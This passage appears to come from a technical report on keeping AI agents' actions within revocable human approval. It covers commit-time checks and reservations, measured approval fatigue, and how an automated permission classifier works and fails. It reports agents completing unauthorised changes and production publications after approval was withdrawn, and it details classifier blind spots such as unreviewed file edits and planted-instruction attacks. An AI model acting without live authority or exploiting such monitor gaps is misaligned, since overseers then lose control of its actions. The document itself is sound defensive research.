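| Exact match | The approval covers this very action | The payment is now for 4,900 euros |
| Eligible path | The action comes from a run that may still act | Somebody has cancelled the agent's run |

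The policy states which parts an action needs. It must always require a live grant and an exact match. Let c be the action, s the state of the records at the moment of commit, and C the set of justifications presented for the action. Then c may commit only if

there is some J in C with grant(J, s) and premises(J, s) and dependencies(J, s) and match(J, c) and path(J, s)

The set C can contain more than one justification, and a single complete one is enough. If two colleagues have each approved the payment and one withdraws, the payment can still go ahead on the other's approval.

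The service must also check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. If it checks the approval and pays a second later, the colleague can withdraw the approval in between. A database can prevent this by locking the relevant records until it has finished both the check and the write.

Santos-Grueiro compared the alternatives on three small test services, with 12 cases in which the action was no longer authorised or never had been. With no check, all 12 actions went through. Rechecking the resource just before the write stopped only three, partly because the recheck covered too few facts and partly because some changes came after it. A full check in the same step as the write stopped all 12 and blocked none of the 12 authorised actions.

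Shu (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, a preprint on a similar design. A program altered the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after approval, which made 4,403 of the actions invalid. Checking only at approval time necessarily let all the invalid actions through. Checking only the exact action at commit let through 61% of them, and checking only the surrounding authority let through 39%. Checking both at commit stopped them all and refused none of the 5,899 actions that were still valid. The changes were artificial, so these percentages do not estimate how often approvals become invalid in practice.

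### Two approvals that must not be combined

The formula requires one justification to have every part. A support ticket example shows why. Somebody gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket at version 7. An edit then makes it version 8. Somebody gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8, but later withdraws it.

| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
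| Approval 4 | No, withdrawn | Yes, for version 8 |

Suppose the software checks each requirement separately. It finds that approval 3 is still in force and that approval 4 was given for the current version, version 8. Both requirements seem to be met, so it changes the ticket, even though no approval for version 8 is still in force. The software should have checked whether any single approval met both requirements.

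The invoice company could make the same mistake if one colleague approved the payment before the supplier's details changed and another approved it afterwards, then withdrew. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) sets a similar rule for leases, which are time-limited permissions. Each action must be valid under a single live lease, because two narrow leases could together permit something neither was meant to allow.

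Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, prevents the mixture by giving each justification an identifier and checking that all its parts carry it. The change could still go ahead on approval 4 alone if that approval were in force. When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check from one of the test systems, the system accepted the mixed approval. It refused the approval once the check was restored. None of the 17 advisories involved mixed approvals, so the danger has so far been seen only in constructed cases.

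### When the approval and the money belong to different services

A company can lock its own records, but the bank cannot lock them while it books a payment. Santos-Grueiro's answer is a reservation, a short-lived permission that carries the result of the check from one service to the other:

1. The company's approval service checks the complete justification.
2. It issues a reservation for that exact action, with an expiry time, a one-time number and the version of the record the action will change.
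3. The service that makes the change checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as the change.

The weakness is that the reservation can outlive the approval. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the service can use it no later than

τ + 2ε

seconds after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, a payment could still go through up to 10.2 seconds after the check, even if the colleague withdrew the approval immediately afterwards. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with simulated clock ticks. A reservation issued at tick 10 was due to expire at tick 12, and the approval was revoked at tick 11. The reservation still worked at tick 12 and failed at tick 13.

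A company that needs revocation to take effect immediately must either be able to cancel the reservation itself or have the two services commit together. Both options require more cooperation from the bank.

A shorter reservation reduces the risk but may expire before anyone can use it. In one test on cloud machines, with 16 processes changing different records at the same time, about 96% of the changes finished when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, and all finished when they lasted one second. In an earlier test, a slower client program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, and almost no changes finished within 100 milliseconds. A reservation should therefore last a little longer than the slowest normal delay.

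Santos-Grueiro also compared reservations with simpler checks in 300 runs that had separate approval and ticket services. Rereading both services before the write caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn after the reread. The reservation design stopped both. But every withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation, so the runs did not test the period when a reservation is weakest.

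The invoice company cannot make such reservations with banks today, so its gateway would have to make the full check just before it sends the payment. Authority could still be revoked in the short time the request takes to reach the bank. *AID-Guard* (2026), another design for agents, also makes submission the cutoff when the outside service cannot join the transaction. A revocation that arrives before the system submits the request blocks it, but a later one does not recall it. After a late revocation, the company would have to ask the bank to cancel the payment.

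### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a proof assistant like the one behind Cedar's proofs, to check two main results. Every change that commits has a complete justification at that moment, and nobody can use a reservation twice. The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The policy lists every fact that matters to the decision.
- The services that issue approvals and confirm facts are honest, nobody can forge their signatures, and they never use an identifier twice.
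- Every change passes through the check, and the check and the change form one step.
- For reservations, the clocks agree to within a known margin.

The proofs depend heavily on these assumptions. Lean also confirmed counterexamples in which one of them fails. For instance, an incomplete policy lets a forbidden change through even when the lock works perfectly. The proofs cover a model, not the Python programs used in the experiments, and they leave out crash recovery and policy changes. The two prototypes that use reservations do not satisfy the assumption about honest issuers, so the proof that approvals cannot be mixed does not apply to them.

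The requirement that every change pass through the check is another instance of complete mediation. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) tested what happens without it. In a small local system, all 18 actions that went through the central service took effect as authorised. Eight others used credentials that bypassed the service. A comparison with the outside system's records detected all eight, but only after they had taken effect.

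### How agents respond to a withdrawn approval

The final check might matter less if agents noticed changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks using local services. Each agent was instructed to make a change only while the approval, and the circumstances under which it was given, still held. Partway through the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts behind it. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model made 36 runs under each of these three conditions, with nothing to block an unauthorised change.

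The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

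The figures for Fable are less reliable than the others because they exclude runs that Anthropic's interface blocked after classifying them as cybersecurity work.

In many of the runs in the first column, the agent had no means of learning about the change, so the column does not show disobedience. But in 14 of the 36, an ordinary read would have revealed the change, and the agents still completed between 8 and 13 of those without authority (6 of 11 for Fable). They rarely reread a fact once they had it.

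Notifying the agent of the change nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures occurred because it sent the write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the agent used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did after the change in 34 of its 36 runs and Sonnet did in 12. A company should therefore send notices instead of relying on the agent to check.

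LangChain, a framework for building agents, pauses when the agent requests a sensitive write and carries it out once a person approves. The model does nothing between the approval and the write, so even a perfectly attentive agent can't stop a write that has lost its authority by then. In tests where the facts changed during the pause, LangChain's standard approval step carried out all 28 writes that had lost their authority, but none went through when CommitGate's check was added.

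Leaving the decision to the model can also block valid actions. In a separate test, the software told each model whether a required fact had become invalid, and the model had to commit or abort without checking further. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions marked as invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones because it required a further check that the test did not allow.

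A company may not notice these errors if it judges an agent only by whether it finishes the task. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents. When the approval disappeared just before the agent was due to make a change, four of the five models tested still made the change in every task, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks.

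### Publishing code after a revocation

Santos-Grueiro also gave the agents two real bugs to fix in Requests, an open-source programming library. The agents had to edit the code, test it and publish it to production. They ran in OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, while a separate release service held the approvals and the published code. In some runs, the release service revoked the approval for production after the agent had read it, without notifying the agent.

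GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each made four such runs without a check on the approval, and all 12 ended with an unauthorised publication to production. With the check, none of the 12 did. The check also let through all 12 publications in runs where nothing had changed. Every version these models published passed its tests, including the unauthorised ones, so testing the code would not have revealed the problem.

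After the refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions told them to use staging if they lost approval for production, and staging had its own approval, so the result doesn't show whether they would have used an unauthorised workaround. None of them checked the status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma seldom reached the publishing step under any condition, so their runs provide little evidence.

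In the 18-task study, the agents were less consistent after a refusal. With the check in place, each model had 42 runs in which there was a permitted way to finish, such as renewing an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol found one in 30 runs, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

### What the check costs

CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to the path from check to write, compared with a simpler program that used the same policy and reservations. The difference therefore measures only the time needed to handle full justifications. The whole path took about 50 milliseconds, most of it spent issuing and using the reservation. Neither delay matters for a payment that has waited ten minutes for a signature.

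Refusing harmless actions is a more serious drawback. In the LangChain tests, each approval covered the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read blocked its write. All five models also sent two approved writes together, and the first invalidated the second by changing the ticket's version. LangChain without the protection carried out both writes, while the protected version refused the second. The refusal is right only if the first write affects the second. The problem grows when many agents share a record. When 16 processes tried to change the same record at once, only one in 16 attempts succeeded.

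The remedy is to tie an approval only to the facts it depends on. The colleague's approval should depend on the supplier's account number and its confirmation. If it depended on the whole supplier record, a corrected phone number would void it. Santos-Grueiro found that, in nine harmless cases, narrow conditions like these allowed every action, while a single counter for the whole service blocked them all. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), which presents a design for merging duplicate records, accepts the broader rule. It concedes that unrelated changes will invalidate pending approvals and that an attacker could delay legitimate work by supplying conflicting information. The colleague may also have to review another request after each needless refusal.

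The company also depends on the service that holds its approvals. If that service is down, Salas's design fails closed, pausing all actions rather than letting agents rely on a saved copy of their permissions. An outage, or an attacker who causes one, can then stop all payments to suppliers. Santos-Grueiro did not test outages.

The hardest requirement is to declare every relevant fact in advance. In one of the five advisories about changed facts, the contents of a script that OpenClaw ran could change after a person had approved the command, even though the command stayed the same. According to GitLab, the first fix, on 7 March 2026, tied approvals to the contents of shell scripts and a few other kinds of script. A review the next day found two kinds that the fix had missed, and a complete fix followed on 9 March.

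Shu measured the effect of such omissions. The design that stopped all 4,403 invalid actions in Shu's own test let through 25% of the attacks in a broader suite written by other researchers. Most of the failures involved facts that the design did not track, such as where data had come from. Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's method let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy and that the suite tests additional requirements. This is a fair objection, but a company that forgot to declare those requirements would get the same result.

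Withdrawing an approval may also fail to cancel everything that came from it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have used a credential to create another one or to start a job that no longer checks the first. If the invoice agent has used its approval to schedule next week's payment at the bank, withdrawing the approval in the company's system leaves that payment in place until somebody cancels it at the bank.

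## How well people and models check what they approve

Effect binding and a fresh check at commit ensure that the bank carries out the payment the colleague signed, but they don't stop the colleague from signing a payment to a thief. The earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile used a guess that an approver notices half of all wrong payments (q = 0.5). The best measurements so far come from coding agents, and some are far below one half.

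### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how well users check commands, because most commands are harmless and a careful user approves harmless commands. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all commands. The 3% of requests that users rejected could include every dangerous command or none.

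Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people check plans more closely. That is plausible, but a developer may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that the prompts wear them out. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have used the mode that skips all permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

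NIST warns of approval fatigue, a decline in reviewers' attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a similar, older problem: people pay less attention to a browser warning the more often they see it. Measuring approval fatigue requires knowing which requests the reviewer should have refused.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested how well people check permission prompts, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Each tester worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

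The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed 6 that a tester had blocked. Therefore, both blocked 137 and both missed 110.

The share of testers who caught the planted command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late. The drop is good evidence of fatigue if the software randomly chose when to show the command, but Anthropic does not say whether it did. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

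The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer connected to a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its account does not list the planted commands or say how many different ones there were. It also gives no figure for harmless commands that the reviewer blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

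If colleagues at the invoice company noticed only 13.6% of wrong payments, reviewing a payment of 4,800 euros would save 0.002 × 0.136 × 4,800 = 1.31 euros on average, less than the 2 euros the review costs. A review would be worthwhile only for payments above about 7,350 euros.

People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

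Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and an unrequested action came up every few prompts, which gives people a reason to keep reading. The unrequested actions were also less clearly unwanted. Thirty of the 34 participants who saw every prompt let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but only 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

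Yan's other two groups suggest that fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. In one, a model screened the 18 actions and showed participants only ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that saw all 18. The last group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan compared whole systems, so the results don't show what caused the difference. Some participants in the last group also joined after random assignment had ended.

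### How the automated reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode uses the reviewer from Anthropic's study. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode, Claude Code applies permission rules first but ignores allow rules broad enough to let it run arbitrary programs. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

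The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own text, because that text could include an argument that the user had implicitly agreed to an action such as a deletion. It doesn't receive tool results either, because these may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent if they look like an attempt to take it over.

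This protection hides the agent's text and tool results from the classifier. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest such actions but blocked others that the user had plainly asked for.

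The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs yes or no without reasoning and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also allows some dangerous actions. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both, so most of the final misses were actions that the first stage had flagged.

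When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not try to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

### Why the 89% and the 17% differ

The reviewer missed 11% of the planted commands in August and 17% of the real actions in March. The real actions were probably harder to judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite shared history. There is less doubt about consent when a clearly dangerous command is planted in an ordinary coding task.

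Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier between the two reports. The difference could be chance, since 17% of 52 is about nine actions, and a sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's data from real use agree with the tester study but are weaker evidence. Its safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

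Two outside companies worked with Anthropic to test deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried to mislead agents with planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without it. The same test provides stronger evidence about OpenAI's equivalent reviewer, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

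### Tests that Anthropic did not commission

The reviewer did far worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but often left the exact target or scope unclear, such as a request to clean up old computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones.

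The classifier does not check edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions, so this is another failure of complete mediation. In one example, it blocked a command to cancel a job outside the user's request, but the agent could remove the same job by editing the file that listed the jobs. Among the actions it did check, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

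Ji and colleagues designed the requests to be hard and warn against comparing their figures with the 17%. Their test environment also kept live records in project files, which made unreviewed edits more dangerous than in most software projects. But vague requests are common, and the classifier is more reliable at detecting a deletion than at determining whether the user wanted it, a weakness Anthropic had also found in its own misses.

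| Test of auto mode | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions, March | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Checking a command is also harder when its text doesn't reveal what it will do. The command "make clean", for instance, normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. If that file is wrong or malicious, the command can delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access, then gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores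 the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues compared auto mode's classifier with Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that also destroyed a file, and on 102 otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was safe. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing the classifier with Caper cut this to 6.9%. On a broader set of coding tasks, the reduction was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so these figures do not measure the product as Anthropic sells it.

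Caper's approver blocked far fewer harmless twins when it had the report of effects. It blocked 61.8% of them when it saw the conversation but no report, and 1.0% with the report. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm as much as the report did, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A stricter reviewer could not have solved this, because the dangerous and harmless commands looked the same.

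Caper can't try out a bank payment, since a payment can't be rolled back. A malicious program might also detect the trial run and behave well until it was over. Neither set of tasks included such a program.

### Fifteen models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the display affects what models approve. They asked 15 language models from nine vendors to approve or refuse 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's own description, the trusted display that the gateway builds from the stored call, and the same display without the agent's explanation.

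The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted display. Every model improved, and the worst refused 90% with the display. All 15 models approved an email with a hidden copy to an outsider when they read the description, which left out the extra recipient, and refused it when they read the display. They refused because the display showed them the recipient, not because they had become better at spotting attacks.

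The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the agent's description, but refused 16% when they read the trusted display. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real messages and reports. The trusted display showed this text, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the model objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw had little effect on the main result, since the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

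The models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker changed a visible detail to another plausible value. Invoice fraud usually works this way, by replacing one account number with another. An approver can't recognise the wrong number by looking at it and needs to compare it with the supplier's record.

Removing the agent's explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the agent's text made its classifier worse, and with the simulated approver, which the explanation misled more than half the time. But the tasks were different. These models saw the true details in a short display next to the explanation, while Anthropic's classifier would have had to find the relevant facts in a long conversation. The experiment included no people, so the earlier reason for leaving the explanation out still applies.

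### Better requests for approval

Asking for approval less often helps if the remaining requests are the important ones. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the last policy came from actions the system no longer asked about. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires and also found that asking about every action was not the safest policy. Both results depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire, and Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18. The case for fewer requests is therefore strongest for people who approve dozens a day.

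An automated reviewer can handle many of the remaining approvals. It doesn't tire, and Caper's model calls cost about two cents per task, so it can check small payments that aren't worth a colleague's time. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer they can hardly control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

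Grouping small decisions into a larger one also reduces the number of requests. The invoice agent could submit Friday's twelve payments as one list, with any new accounts at the top. The approver can then see patterns that are hidden when requests arrive separately, such as three invoices from one supplier in a week. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. When payments are grouped, the approval must be bound to the whole list, and a colleague who approves it without reading it releases all twelve payments.

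A limit on pending requests, like the one in ASU, should also cover requests from several agents to the same approver, because the agents share that person's attention. When the approver reaches the limit, further payment requests should wait or go to another approver.

The company can measure q by copying Anthropic's method. It could occasionally insert false payments that the gateway will never send, and count how often colleagues refuse them. Telling staff about these tests in advance would also give them a reason to keep reading what they approve.

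Displays usually give the least information at the point of approval, where people need it most. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most informative displays accompany plans and file edits, while most approval prompts in commercial use show only a raw command on one line. For a payment, the equivalent would be showing only the tool's name and its arguments. The approver would do better with a display that starts with what is unusual, such as "This account number changed yesterday, and nobody has confirmed it." The amount, the matching order and the previous account number can follow. If nothing is unusual, the display should indicate that briefly, so that warnings stand out.

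## How many signers, and how independent

If one colleague catches few of the wrong payments, the company can ask a second to check every payment too. How much this helps depends on how many errors the second colleague catches that the first one misses.

### What a second signer adds

Suppose that both colleagues must approve a payment, so either can stop it. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. If they catch shares q₁ and q₂ of the wrong payments, together they catch

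1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

Two colleagues who each catch 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, together catch 1 − 0.864 × 0.864 = 25.4%. A colleague who catches 13.6% and a model that catches 89%, the rate of Anthropic's automated reviewer, together catch 90.5%. If the model already reviews every payment, adding the colleague raises the catch rate by only 1.5 percentage points. By the earlier formula, the colleague's check of a 4,800-euro payment would then save 14 cents on average and cost 2 euros.

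Even 1.5 points is too high, because the testers and the reviewer did not err independently. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught 6, which added 0.6 points to what the reviewer caught alone. A shortfall that large is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps some of the commands looked harmless to both.

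### Failures with a common cause

Engineers have long had this problem with backup equipment. A power station may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but a flood can stop both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for it. A fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the other component too, and the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

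βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each of two signers. If the two compromises are independent, the attacker controls both with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. If one-tenth of each signer's risk instead comes from a shared cause that compromises both, the probability is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045² ≈ 0.0070, nearly three times as high.

A third required signature would help much less when a shared cause can defeat all the signers. With independent signers, it would cut the risk from 0.0025 to 0.000125. With β at 0.1, it would cut the risk only from 0.0070 to 0.0051. Keeping two signers and halving β would cut it slightly further, to 0.0048, without requiring anyone to review more payments.

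Engineers estimate β from records of past failures. The invoice company has no such records for its signers, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every signer, but a real one might affect only two of three.

### Any two of three

Requiring two particular people to sign also means that approval has to wait if either is ill or on holiday. If each is independently available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time.

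A threshold scheme accepts signatures from any m of n signers. If the signers are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least m of them is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k signers from n. Replacing p with 0.9 gives the chance that enough signers are available.

| Signatures needed | Attacker controls enough signers, if independent | The same, with β = 0.1 | Enough signers available |
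|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 0.81 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.00725 | 0.0109 | 0.972 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0059 | 0.991 |

Requiring two of three signers instead of two of two cuts the share of payments that have to wait from 19% to 2.8%. It also nearly triples the risk when signers are independent, because an attacker can succeed with any of three pairs. With independent signers, three of five has both less risk and fewer delayed payments than two of two, but a shared cause removes most of its security advantage, and three people have to review every payment.

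All these figures assume that a signer whom the attacker does not control will refuse a bad payment. Careless signers can make a threshold scheme worse than a single reviewer. If three colleagues each catch 13.6% of wrong payments and any two approvals suffice, the scheme stops a wrong payment only when at least two of them refuse it, which happens 5% of the time. After one refusal, the agent can still get approval from the other two. A refusal should therefore be final, as in Schrock's draft, so that the third colleague can stand in for someone absent but cannot overrule someone who refused.

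If too few signers answer in time, the gateway has to refuse. If it used two of two but waived the signature of anyone who was away, about 18% of payments would go out on one signature and 1% on none. An attacker could raise these odds by waiting for a holiday or keeping one signer offline. Colleagues in a hurry may create the same gap. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of hospital practice, lists the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip a required check. Naming substitutes in advance keeps payments moving without dropping the second signature.

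The gateway can enforce a threshold by counting separate signatures, but then anyone who controls the gateway's code can change the count. A threshold signature enforces it cryptographically. Each signer holds a share of one private key, and any m signers, but no fewer, can jointly produce a valid signature. The bank checks the signature against a single public key, so it does not need a list of the company's signers. If the signers also generate their shares jointly, the whole key never exists on any one device where it could be stolen.

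The usual threshold signature looks the same whichever signers took part. A company that wants to know who approved a payment therefore has to keep each person's signed approval as well. The cryptography also does not ensure that the signers know what they are signing. In the Bybit theft of 2025, genuine signers approved a transaction that a tampered web page had disguised.

### What signers share

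Two signers with different names and different keys can still fail together if they depend on the same thing.

| What both signers share | One fault that defeats both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A tampered page shows both of them the wrong payee | Two displays, each built from the stored payment by different software |
| Device | Malware on one laptop uses both keys | A separate phone for each key |
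| Administrator | One person registers new keys under both names | Two administrators for any change to the keys |
| Incentives | Both are judged on how quickly they pay suppliers | A signer from another department |
| Model family | Both models misread the same invoice in the same way | A person, or a fixed check against the supplier's record |

Signers can also share a source of information. If both look up the account number in the supplier's record, and a clerk has been tricked into changing that record, both will approve the payment. It would be better for one signer to compare the invoice with the order and the other to phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the change. Signers are more likely to catch each other's mistakes if they use different methods.

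### Models that make the same mistakes

A second language model is cheap and always available as a second signer, but it may repeat the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers.

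Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

An approver can share errors with the agent as well as with other approvers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. It often inflated scores most for models from its own company. If the invoice agent misreads an invoice, an approver that uses a model from the same company may be more likely to misread it too.

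Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. Each model chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with reference judgements. They measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, with 0 meaning no correlation and 1 meaning that the models always err together. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

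n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table shows the results for 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgements. Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and run, and those in this test were small.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
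| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For two approvers that each miss a share p of wrong payments, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

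If each misses 11%, a second approver would cut the misses to 1.2% under independence, but only to 6.7% with a correlation of 0.56.

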